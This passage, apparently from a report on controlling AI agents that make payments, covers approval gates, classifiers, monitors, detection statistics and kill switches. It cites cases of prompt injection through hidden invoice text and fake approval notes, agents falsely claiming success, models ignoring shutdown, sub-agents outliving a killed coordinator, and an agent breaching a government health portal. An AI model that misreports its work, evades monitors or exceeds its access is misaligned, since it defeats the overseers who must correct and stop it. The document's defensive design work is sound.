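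Ray also examines whether a program can tell in advance if a set of rules will ever block anything, which would help a company find mistakes in a mandate. No program can do this for every set of rules with two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. A program can do it for a simpler class, in which counters only go up and the rules compare them with fixed numbers. That class includes spending limits and bans after revocation, which is a good reason to keep mandates as simple as Racioppi proposes.

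### The cost of judging content

These proofs assume that the check receives correct facts. An amount or account number is easy to read, but a rule against emailing personal information to strangers requires a judgment about the email's contents. The check then needs a classifier, usually another language model, which will sometimes miss a violation or block something harmless. A stricter setting misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless actions.

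Ray tested 23 models as classifiers on 97 legitimate instructions and 35 malicious ones from AgentDojo, a set of security tests for agents. A calibration method set each classifier's strictness to meet a chosen limit on the share of malicious instructions it missed. With a limit of 5%, the method blocked every instruction for all 23 models. This mainly reflects the small sample, because each calibration used half of the 35 malicious instructions and the method needs at least 19 to guarantee 5%, even if the classifier catches every one. With a limit of 10%, one model, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the legitimate ones.

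Misses also accumulate when an agent tries repeatedly. If each miss is independent, the chance that at least one violation gets through is:

1 − (1 − miss rate)^attempts

A classifier that misses 5% of violations would have a 64% chance of letting at least one of 20 through. Attackers can also raise the miss rate. When Ray inserted a short text claiming that an administrator had already approved the request, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 models.

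In another experiment, Ray ran a small agent through 949 test episodes with and without a classifier checking its tool calls:

| Check | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | None | 25.4% |
| Stricter classifier | 0.4% | 78% | 18.0% |
| Lighter classifier | 3.2% | 12% | 24.3% |

The stricter classifier prevented most attacks, but the agent completed almost a third fewer tasks. With the lighter classifier, the agent completed nearly as many tasks as before, but the effect on attacks was too small to rule out chance. The agent completed only a quarter of its tasks even without a check, so the drop in completed tasks might be larger or smaller for a more capable agent.

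Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. When Ray compared 389 episodes with and without the stricter classifier, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but 5 succeeded only with it. Recordings of an unchecked agent therefore cannot fully predict how it will behave once a check refuses its requests.

A company can avoid some of these problems by using exact rules for amounts, payees and totals, and by sending doubtful content to a person for review instead of refusing it. But if a classifier flagged 12% of the looping agent's 7,200 requests an hour, someone would have to review 864 requests every hour.

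## Human approval of individual actions

The supplier-payments agent's mandate includes an approval gate that holds every payment over £1,000 until a person approves or rejects it. This protects the company only if the person sees the payment's real details and the bank makes the payment as approved.

### From the request to the payment

Suppose the agent requests £4,000 for a pump supplier. A sound approval has four steps:

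1. The gate holds the payment before its commit point. The agent has no other credential it could use to pay.
2. The reviewer sees the payee, account number, amount, currency and date on a screen that the company or its bank controls. Ordinary code copies these details from the tool call, so the agent cannot reword them.
3. The reviewer approves or refuses, and the software signs the decision together with a hash of the exact details.
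4. Just before the commit point, the payment service compares the payment with the approved details and refuses it if anything differs.

If the reviewer does not answer in time, the request expires and no money moves.

*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) applies this sequence to a fictional bank whose customers can ask an assistant to explain an electricity bill and help pay it. The assistant may read the bill and prepare the payment without asking. The customer then reviews the payment in the bank's own interface, and the approval covers the account, payee, amount, currency, execution date and the conditions under which it stays valid. The bank's payment service checks the approval record and its current policy before it pays. It blocks payments if it loses a required payment control or cannot keep a durable record. The case is a design exercise, and nobody has tested whether the method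 leads to better decisions.

A trusted screen can accurately show an account number that belongs to a criminal. If hidden text in an electricity bill has replaced the company's account number with the criminal's, few customers will notice, because few know the real one. A note that the customer has never paid this account before would help more than the number alone.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates approval of a payment from the power to make it. In the paper's example, a company's treasury asks for a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC, a dollar-backed token, to one named recipient, and the agent proposes 7,500. The software checks that the recipient is on an approved list, that the account holds enough money and that enough people have approved this transfer. It issues a grant, which permits this transfer once, only if all three checks pass.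 The payment service uses up the grant in the same indivisible step as the payment.

The same design would treat changes to the £4,000 payment as follows:

| After the approval | What the payment service does |
|---|---|
| The agent replaces the supplier's account number | Refuses, because the details no longer match the approval |
| The amount rises to £4,900 | Refuses, although the mandate allows up to £10,000 with confirmation |
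| The payment date moves from Friday to Monday | Refuses until the reviewer approves the new date |
| Nothing changes, but the approval expires | Refuses |
| The agent sends the approved payment twice | Pays once and refuses the second request |

The service would also refuse a reduction to £3,900, so the software never has to determine which changes are harmless.

Wu and colleagues tested a small prototype. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous requests were made to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, a revocation competed with a payment. The revocation blocked the payment if it came first and had no effect if it came later. The tests do not show that a real agent has no other route to the bank, or that the original request matched what the treasury wanted. If another payment changes the recorded state of the account, the software has to decide again, though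 it may be able to reuse the human's approval.

Holding one action for approval also does not guarantee that the agent's other actions wait. A later section covers software pauses that fail to hold parallel actions.

### What the reviewer needs to see

The exact details of a single action may not show a reviewer that anything is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

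The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
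| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen contained a sentence explaining that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, but not whether this was allowed. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further effect of stating the consequence is uncertain, with a plausible range after adjustment from about 20 percentage points fewer wrong approvals to 4 points more. The volunteers came from social media, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

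The volunteers also saw correct statements of the consequence, which a real system would have to infer. In a separate test, the researchers' monitoring software detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), and a reviewer would have received no useful warning about the other 13.

For the £4,000 payment, the equivalent sentence might be "The company already paid this invoice on Tuesday". It should come from the accounting system, because the looping agent may have no record that the first payment succeeded.

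A clearer screen can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked an agent's work. With the usual list of steps and summaries, they missed small errors with large consequences. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

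### Separation of duties and two-person approval

Companies commonly prevent one employee from both requesting and releasing a payment. This separation of duties makes fraud harder because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. By the same principle, the person who writes an agent's instructions should not be the only one who approves its payments, and the agent must not have access to an approver's login.

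Two-person approval requires two authorised people to approve the same details. Otherwise, an agent could combine one person's approval of £4,000 with another's approval of £4,900.

Suppose each of two reviewers catches 70% of wrong payments. If their mistakes are independent, the second catches 70% of the 30% that the first missed, so together they catch 91%. But if both read the same explanation, in which the agent describes a new account number as a routine update, whatever misled the first reviewer will probably mislead the second. If the second catches only 10% of what the first missed, together they catch 73%.

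*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a software reviewer that Anthropic built for its coding agent, Claude Code. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to allow a dangerous action. It also performed worse when Anthropic included the agent's messages and tool results.

Two human approvers can likewise work from separate evidence. One could compare the payment with the purchase order, while the other phones the supplier on a number the company already had. Each should decide before seeing the other's answer.

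### When a review is worth its cost

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for software that reads financial documents. A person should review an item if the cost of the review plus the expected loss after review is lower than the expected loss without review.

For a payment, the expected loss without a review is the probability of an error times the loss that the company could not recover. A review removes the share of this loss that the reviewer catches. The company should therefore ask if:

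catch rate × error probability × unrecoverable loss > cost of review

Suppose a review costs £3 and catches 70% of errors, 0.5% of payments are wrong, and the company cannot recover any of a wrong payment. Reviewing a £4,000 payment then saves 0.7 × 0.005 × £4,000 = £14 on average, so the company should require approval. Reviewing a £400 payment saves £1.40, which is less than the review costs, so the company should let the agent pay without approval. The average saving equals the cost of the review at about £857, which makes the mandate's £1,000 threshold reasonable.

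Whether a payment is worth reviewing depends on the payee as well as the amount. If a regular supplier would return 90% of a mistaken £4,000 payment, the unrecoverable loss is £400 and the review again saves just £1.40. But if 5% of payments to new account numbers are wrong, reviewing a £400 payment to one of them saves £14. A company that can estimate these differences should set separate review thresholds for new and established payees.

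The rule also applies to adding a second approver. For the £4,000 payment, an independent second reviewer saves another £4.20 on average, which justifies a second £3 review. If the second reviewer catches only 10% of what the first missed, the saving falls to £0.60, less than the review costs.

A legal duty to have a person review a decision applies even if the review costs more than it saves. California, for example, requires a qualified professional to decide whether to refuse care on medical grounds. An insurer's comparison of costs and savings would also omit much of the harm to the patient.

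Rare, very large losses are another exception. Suppose a company believes that one in a million of its £2 million payments is wrong. Reviewing a payment would save an average of £1.40, so under the rule the company would not review these payments. But it may not survive a single such loss, and it cannot know the error rate that precisely. Even after 10,000 such payments without an error, it could be only about 95% confident that the rate was below 3 in 10,000. At that rate, each review would save an average of £420. A company should therefore require approval for payments above a fixed amount, whatever its estimate of the error rate.

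### How carefully people review

The 70% catch rate is an assumption, and the available evidence suggests it may be optimistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. According to the report, the bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Approval fatigue is a related problem, in which people stop paying close attention after many similar requests.

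Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of these requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. The company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

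Anthropic's software reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making it the default. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than an accountant who releases the company's money. In an earlier test, the software reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

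If the accountant caught only 13.6% of errors, reviewing the £4,000 payment would save £2.72, less than the £3 the review costs. At a catch rate of 5%, only payments above £12,000 would justify a review. Adding more requests can therefore make each review less useful.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People in one group approved or refused each action individually. They approved 40.3% of the seven unwanted actions and spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

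Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the unwanted actions. The groups are not perfectly comparable, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the rules group, and people in that group did not see requests for actions they had set to "never". But the result suggests that people who postpone a decision do not necessarily make it more carefully later.

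Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they found it useful. Twelve of the 34 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, which is harder to explain.

### Can a person approve everything?

Bank of America's chief executive wants a human to approve money leaving an account. This is practical for a household with ten bills a month. The median approval time with the best screen Hossain and colleagues tested was 33 seconds, and at that rate ten approvals would take less than six minutes.

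At the same speed, reviewing the looping agent's 7,200 requests an hour would take 67 people working without a break and cost £21,600 an hour. Even the 864 requests an hour that a lighter classifier might flag would take eight people. If reviewers spent only eight seconds on each request, as in Yan's study, 16 people could handle all 7,200, but they might approve many requests they should refuse.

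Universal approval would slow the loop's payments. Even with one reviewer who approved everything, the loop would pay out about £43,000 an hour instead of £2.88 million, and the growing queue would be a warning. But genuine invoices would wait in the same queue, and the £20,000 daily limit keeps losses lower without taking up anyone's time.

Having a person approve every action is a poor use of attention even without a loop. Reviewing 150 invoices of £400 at the end of a month would take one person about 83 minutes and cost £450. At a 70% catch rate, the review would save £210 on average, and the catch rate would probably fall before the last invoice.

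A better use of approval is to ask about a few important actions and present them clearly. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's earlier study looked irreversible, so requiring approval only for such actions would interrupt people far less often. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans because they dislike them rather than because they have spotted a danger, but the difference suggests that people do engage with some decisions. Singapore's guidance on agents, covered in a later section, also places approvals at checkpoints rather than at every step.

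The timing of a request matters too. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming an agent's work at intermediate points reduced task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred this approach. These results do not show that people caught more dangerous actions. An approval request must still come before the commit point, which may be long before the task ends.

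*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends reserving people's attention for decisions that need judgment and grouping related actions for review. It also suggests asking reviewers what assumption their approval rests on. The company could group its 150 invoices into one list, with possible duplicates and new account numbers at the top. The approval would have to cover that exact list, so that the agent could not add a 151st payment afterwards. The basic design by Wu and colleagues authorises only one action at a time, so the software would also need to issue a separate grant for each payment.

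Experienced users often move from approving actions to supervising the agent as it works. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns rather than 5%. Supervision can work when the agent edits code that the user can restore, but it may be too late to interrupt the agent after it has made a £4,000 payment.

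*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing, because heavy workloads, incomplete information and badly placed approval steps can weaken it. A payments company should also measure how many errors its reviewers catch instead of assuming 70%. If it limits approvals to ten payments a day, one reviewer can check them all on screen in less than six minutes and has time to phone a supplier about a new account number.

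## Continuous monitoring and the decision to stop

A company that limits human approval to ten payments a day lets its agent make the rest without a person checking them first. Continuous monitoring has to catch mistakes in those payments quickly, because slow detection caused most of the loss in the loop example.

### What to watch

The simplest check compares each completed action with the agent's mandate. The rule check makes the same comparison before the commit point, but an agent that found another credential may have bypassed it. If the bank's statement lists a payment that the rule check never permitted, the company should suspend the agent at once.

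Other faults show only across many actions. Warning signs include a jump in the number of payments, a run of new payees, repeated payments for the same thing, and a rise in refunds and cancelled orders, which often means that somebody is undoing the agent's work. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested 12 agent configurations in 960 payment runs, of which 175 failed. The agents paid twice in 55 runs and paid more than the listed price in another 55, together 63% of the failures.

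A monitor needs the right records to recognise such patterns. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, note that a duplicate charge and a genuine repeat purchase can have the same amount, seller and timing. Only a code that identifies each intended purchase tells them apart. In the real payment data they examined, every payment carried the agent's identity but only 0.47% carried a session number, so a monitor that kept its history by session would have almost no history.

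The monitor should also use its own read-only credential to compare the agent's actions with their effects in the bank's ledger or the patient's record. The monitor needs watching too, because a lack of alarms may mean that it has crashed. It can send a signal every few seconds to a separate system, which raises an alarm if the signals stop. These signals show only that the software is running, so the company should also compare totals. For example, if the bank lists 7,200 payments in an hour but only 7,100 were processed by the monitor, the monitor missed 100.

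An agent that pays suppliers should stop making payments when its monitor is down. Srivastava and Paul note that checks based on an agent's history are difficult to apply to new agents, which have none. A company can give new agents low limits until they build up a history, and block payments only when the history service fails.

### Why the agent's own report is not enough

Agents often report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 recorded runs from a simulated customer-service test. In one run, an airline agent told a customer that it had processed a $686 refund, but the database showed none. Agents claimed success in 45% of their failed airline tasks and 48% of their failed retail tasks. In telephone support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the share was 3%. This suggests that independent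 checks help, although telephone support was the only setting with such a check and also differed from the others in other ways.

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) measured what happens when a system accepts an agent's report of completion without checking it. In three sets of 56 trials, agents falsely reported completion in 16%, 38% and 66% of cases. Checking the actual state at the time of each report would have let through one false report across all three sets.

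A fault can also go unnoticed when an agent's report is honest. If an agent refunds the correct amount without first checking that the customer is eligible, it sends the customer the same final message as if it had followed the procedure.

A tool call may not show what was actually stored. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) kept the approved call the same in its tests but altered the stored result, for example by adding one to a refund amount or changing an account's email address. A monitor has to read the record itself to detect such changes.

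### Rules, statistics and language models

Fixed rules are fast and precise but catch only the faults their author anticipated. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk with a written procedure and a scripted agent that always followed it. Mohammadi then inserted one fault into each of 300 copies of the agent's runs and compared them with 100 clean runs. Eight fixed rules raised no false alarms and caught every fault of four kinds, such as a refund of the wrong amount. They caught none of the other two kinds, such as an invented promise in the agent's reply, because no rule covered them.

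Mohammadi also tested language models as reviewers. One that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the clean ones. For the four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged the faulty run exactly as often as the clean run it came from, so it was reacting to the type of case rather than detecting the fault. When the same model saw every step and was instructed to check each one, it flagged 86% of the faulty runs and no clean ones, but missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. In one run that it approved, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records.

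These were small models that run on a single workstation, and larger ones may do better. A detection rate means little by itself. An even smaller model caught 99% of the faulty runs, but it did so by flagging 397 of all 400 runs.

*AgentTrust* (2026) combined rules with a language model that reviewed every action the rules had not already blocked. On 630 scenarios, the model's review reduced missed problems from 6.4% to 0.3% but raised false alarms from 2.1% to 4.8%. The model was often cautious because it had no information about the company's policies or whether the system was a test system.

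| Monitor | Problems caught | False alarms | Time per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules (Mohammadi) | 66.7% | 0% | Almost none |
| Language model that checks each step (Mohammadi) | 85.7% | 0% | 10.4 seconds |
| Fixed rules (*AgentTrust*) | 93.6% | 2.1% | 2 milliseconds |
| Fixed rules, then a language model (*AgentTrust*) | 99.7% | 4.8% | About 1.6 seconds when the model takes part |

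The two pairs of results come from different tests, so only the rows within each pair are comparable. Rules can perform much worse than they did in these tests. In *StepShield* (2026), a set of pattern-matching rules caught 86% of rogue behaviour but flagged 78% of harmless behaviour, while a language model caught 95.4% and flagged 5.6%, respectively.

A statistical detector learns what is normal and looks for departures from it. Srivastava and Paul built one that compares payments with each agent's own spending, among other checks. It flagged 410 of 411 sessions in which an agent had accidentally paid twice, but only 3% of those in which a genuine seller charged 15–70% too much. Honest prices also vary by that much, and catching more overcharging would have meant refusing about a fifth of legitimate traffic. For eight of the 20 kinds of fraud in the test, the detector did no better than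 chance. The traffic was synthetic, though based on real payment data. Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI, the company behind the detector, which makes their mostly negative findings more credible.

Statistical detectors can be better than language models at recognising false claims of success. Advani's detector, which counts words and phrases, gave a false success a higher risk score than a genuine one 83% of the time, compared with 64% for the best language-model reviewer and 50% for guessing. The reviewers tended to rate a run as successful when its closing message was confident, even when their instructions listed what to verify. Advani also reports a comparison that exaggerates the difference, in which the detector found 72% of false successes when it flagged a tenth of all runs, against 13% for the best reviewer. The published figures imply that about 45% of the reviewer's cases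 were false successes, so even a perfect reviewer that flagged a tenth of its cases could have found only 22% of the false successes.

The detector took about one millisecond per run and the reviewers about four seconds, though the reviewers were models from 2024 and 2025. The detector learns the vocabulary of one business, so its score fell to about 69% when Advani trained it on airline cases and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. A company would need 50–100 labelled examples of each kind to adapt it.

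*Trajectory Guard* (2026) found a smaller difference in speed. A compact model trained on sequences of agent steps took 32 milliseconds, while language-model reviewers took 556–734 milliseconds. Even a one-second delay matters with a fast agent. If a 10.4-second review ran alongside the looping agent's payments, the agent would make about 21 more payments before the review finished. A company can run rules and statistical checks on every action and use the language model only for unclear cases, where it can read the invoice and the purchase order.

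### When almost every alarm is false

Harmful actions are rare, so a monitor with good test results can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so under 1% of its alarms are real.

In general:

share of alarms that are real = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

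Here p is the share of actions that are harmful, d is the share of harmful actions the monitor catches and f is the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags. *StepShield* applies the formula to its language-model reviewer. In a test set where 8.1% of cases were rogue, 60% of the reviewer's alarms were real. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, about one alarm in 590 would be real.

Checking all 10,094 alarms in the example at £3 each would cost about £30,300 and take a reviewer more than 92 hours. If each harmful action costs £400 and reviewers recognise 70% of the true alarms, the company avoids £26,600 in losses, which is less than the checks cost. At £4,000 per harmful action, it avoids £266,000. But reviewers who see about 105 false alarms for every true one may well recognise fewer than 70% of the true ones.

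Small tests cannot rule out this problem. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) tested a rule-based monitor on shopping and finance assistants. The monitor raised no alarms in the 50 harmless conversations of each case study, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be almost 6%. With Mohammadi's 100 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 3.6%, which would mean about 36,000 false alarms in the example above.

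A stricter alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. When Srivastava and Paul set their detector to flag at most 20% of harmless sessions, it caught 69% of the attacks. With that limit lowered to 5% it caught 44%, and at 1% it caught 26%.

Adding detectors can increase false alarms. Srivastava and Paul found that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of harmless traffic, together sent 47% of it for review. The company can instead require two checks to agree. If a second, independent check with the same accuracy examined the 10,094 alarms, it would keep about 90 of the 95 true ones and 100 of the false ones. Nearly half of the remaining alarms would then be real. The benefit shrinks if both checks make the same mistakes, as when the same explanation misleads two human reviewers.

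For very small payments, no threshold makes individual review worthwhile. The median payment in Srivastava and Paul's data was $0.007, and they assume that a review costs 143 times as much, at $1. They conclude that a person should review an agent once enough evidence has built up against it, rather than its individual payments. They estimate that running the detector costs less than the payments it protects once the median payment exceeds about $0.05, so a company with £400 invoices has more options.

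### Detecting a change in rate

A monitor can add up weak evidence with a cumulative-sum detector, a method that the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control. It keeps a score that rises when an agent is busier than normal:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − baseline − k)

S(t) is the score after minute t, and x(t) is the number of refunds the agent made in that minute. The baseline is the normal number of refunds per minute. The allowance k stops small fluctuations from raising the score, and max(0, …) stops quiet periods from pushing it below zero. The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches h.

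Suppose an agent normally makes 4 refunds a minute, and a fault raises this to 10. With k = 3 and h = 15, each minute adds 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 to the score, which starts at 0 and reaches 15 after about five minutes. This triggers the alarm even if no single minute looks alarming. By then, the agent has made about 30 more refunds than normal.

A lower h gives an earlier alarm but more false ones. The intervals below assume that refunds normally arrive independently of one another, at an average of 4 a minute:

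| h | Time to detect a rise to 10 a minute | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | About 2 minutes | 34 hours |
| 9 | About 3 minutes | 1 month |
| 12 | About 4 minutes | Nearly 2 years |
| 15 | About 5 minutes | About 40 years |

A simpler detector that raised an alarm at 10 or more refunds in one minute would also react within about two minutes, but it would raise a false alarm roughly every two hours. The 40-year figure is too optimistic in practice because real refunds come in bursts, for instance after a shop sells a batch of faulty kettles, and each burst could trigger an alarm. A company should therefore choose h by running the detector on its own past data.

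The detector can miss a small, lasting change. If the rate rises from 4 to 6 refunds a minute, an average minute lowers the score by 1, so an alarm is unlikely even though the agent makes 2,880 extra refunds a day. A smaller k would catch this but cause more false alarms. Srivastava and Paul warn that a patient seller can gradually shift what a detector treats as normal, so a person should approve any change to the baseline.

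The looping supplier-payments agent makes 120 wrong payments a minute and would trigger the alarm at the end of the first minute. The £20,000 daily limit would stop it sooner, after 25 seconds. The detector is more useful for a slower fault that stays within the limits for hours.

### A detection that took 54 days

On 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that the company found it while reviewing old runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

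OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, another 29 days later, on 10 September. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw it during a daily check almost 36 hours after it arrived. OpenAI accepted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better. The agency's systems had not detected the access either, and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

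The review could find the incident only because OpenAI had kept records of the runs. A company that discovers a new kind of fault should likewise search its old logs for earlier cases. An agent that made one wrong £400 payment a day for 54 days would lose £21,600 without coming near a £20,000 daily limit. The delay after 12 August shows that detection helps only if the alarm reaches someone who can act on it. A warning about a payments agent should go to a staffed phone line or on-call system rather than a shared mailbox, which may go unread overnight.

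### Graded responses

If the only possible response is to stop every agent, staff will hesitate to use it on an uncertain alarm. A company can prepare smaller steps:

| Response | Possible trigger | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one action | The first payment to a new account number | One supplier waits |
| Lower the limits | The cumulative-sum score reaches 9 | More payments need approval |
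| Suspend one agent | The score reaches 15, or the bank lists a payment that the rule check never permitted | All of that agent's work waits |
| Stop all agents | Several agents with the same underlying model repeat the same fault | Staff have to take over or postpone all the agents' work |

Lowering a limit can be effective. If the company cut the supplier-payments agent's automatic limit from £1,000 to £100, each £400 payment in the loop would need a person's approval, while small genuine invoices would still go through automatically.

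Software should respond without waiting for a person if:

probability that the alarm is real × loss while waiting > probability that it is false × cost of an unnecessary response

If a faulty agent loses £800 a second, it loses £96,000 in the 120 seconds a person takes to decide whether to stop it. Even if an alarm has only a 1% chance of being real, waiting costs £960 on average. Suspending supplier payments for two minutes costs much less, so the software should suspend the agent first and let the person decide afterwards.

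This calculation covers one alarm at a time. If the monitor in the earlier example suspended an agent for two minutes after each of its 10,094 alarms, the agents would lose 14 days of working time. The company should therefore respond to most alarms by holding only the action in question, and suspend an agent only on stronger evidence. Srivastava and Paul use a lower threshold for review and a higher one for blocking. In their main test, the detector flagged 6.5% of harmless sessions but blocked only 0.9%.

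A monitor that misses most faults can still be useful for automatic suspension if its alarms are reliable. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for agents stuck in loops. At its strictest setting on one set of software-engineering runs, it caught only 11.3% of failures but raised no false alarms. On other sets of runs, the same kind of monitor stopped agents too often, so a company would have to test it on its own agents first.

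Waiting for a person to decide can do less harm than stopping the agent immediately. For example, if an agent renews prescriptions, an unnecessary suspension may leave patients without medicine, while the harm from one more wrong renewal may take weeks to appear. A doctor could check the doubtful renewals while the agent continued with the rest.

### Who can order a stop

Each agent needs a person who is responsible for it. Frontier Enterprise's *Do AI agents in banking need a kill switch?*, an unsigned opinion piece, recommends that banks register every agent with a named human owner, a written scope, an audit trail and a kill switch. It also suggests that banks ask whether they can turn an agent off without taking down something they need. The owner should settle that question before an alarm goes off.

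The owner will sometimes be asleep or on holiday, so a person on duty must also have the power to stop the agent. Qi and colleagues include channels for alerts, approvals and human takeover among an agent system's basic components, with defined roles and rules for escalating problems. If the agent acts quickly, the person on duty should be able to suspend it before informing someone more senior. In OpenAI's September incident, the run continued for about two hours after a reviewer started work.

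A company can decide in advance what happens when nobody answers an alarm. For example, the software could suspend the agent if nobody answers an alarm about supplier payments within two minutes. Anyone who wants the agent to continue would then have to approve that under their own name.

More people should have the authority to take the smaller steps than the larger ones. For example, any accounts clerk could hold a payment, the person on duty could suspend one agent, and a few senior managers, at least one of whom is always reachable, could stop all agents. The head of a team with a target for processed invoices should not be the only person who can suspend the team's agent, because suspending it would make the target harder to meet.

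People also need to know that they will not be punished for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary. In the payments example, a clerk who hesitates for one minute costs the company £48,000, while a needless suspension delays a few invoices until someone has checked them.

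## How a kill switch removes an agent's power to act

After a clerk orders the supplier-payments agent to stop, the loss keeps growing by £800 a second until a system rejects the agent's next payment. The delay depends mainly on where the stop takes effect.

### Five places to stop an agent

The runtime that sends the model's requests to the bank is ordinary software. As Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026), the company can therefore stop it by revoking the credential, closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever the model outputs. In tests, models have not always complied with shutdown instructions, so a stop must not depend on the agent's cooperation.

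| Where the stop acts | What happens | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The model reads an order to stop | Any tool call the model outputs anyway |
| Process | The company ends the program that runs the model | Calls by sub-agents and other copies |
| Credential | The company withdraws the agent's keys | Calls with tokens that services still accept, or with a key nobody knew about |
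| Tool gateway | The server between the agent and its tools refuses every call | Calls through a gateway that missed the order, or through a route around it |
| Bank or record system | The service refuses the agent's requests | Actions at other services |

None of these stops recalls a payment that the bank has already accepted. The next section covers queued and delegated work.

*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) criticises OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, for relying on instructions. OpenClaw inserts the owner's rules into every prompt, and the model has to interpret them. The paper recommends fixed permission checks instead. An instruction can still help just before a harder stop by giving a working agent time to save its notes.

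Ending the process is more reliable, but the agent may have started sub-agents with their own credentials. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) ran five sub-agents under one coordinating agent and then killed the coordinator. The sub-agents made another 175 tool calls in the next 45 seconds, and their tokens would have stayed valid for almost an hour longer. Under *AgentStripes* (2026), a model for grading the maturity of agent systems, an emergency stop counts only if halting the agent also stops the work in progress.

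The process may also restart, because many servers relaunch crashed programs automatically. Blycha and colleagues describe OpenShell, a runtime from the chipmaker NVIDIA that issues new credentials at each restart and invalidates the old ones. Copies holding the old credentials can then no longer act, but the restarted agent can, unless the company running it also blocks new credentials. NVIDIA claims that its separate monitoring hardware, Sentry, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary, but a quarantine cannot recall requests already sent.

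Revoking the agent's credential cuts off access for every process that uses it. Revocation should also invalidate every credential derived from that one, including those of sub-agents, or the company will have to find and stop each sub-agent separately. But it does not disable unrelated keys, such as the one the PocketOS agent found in another file.

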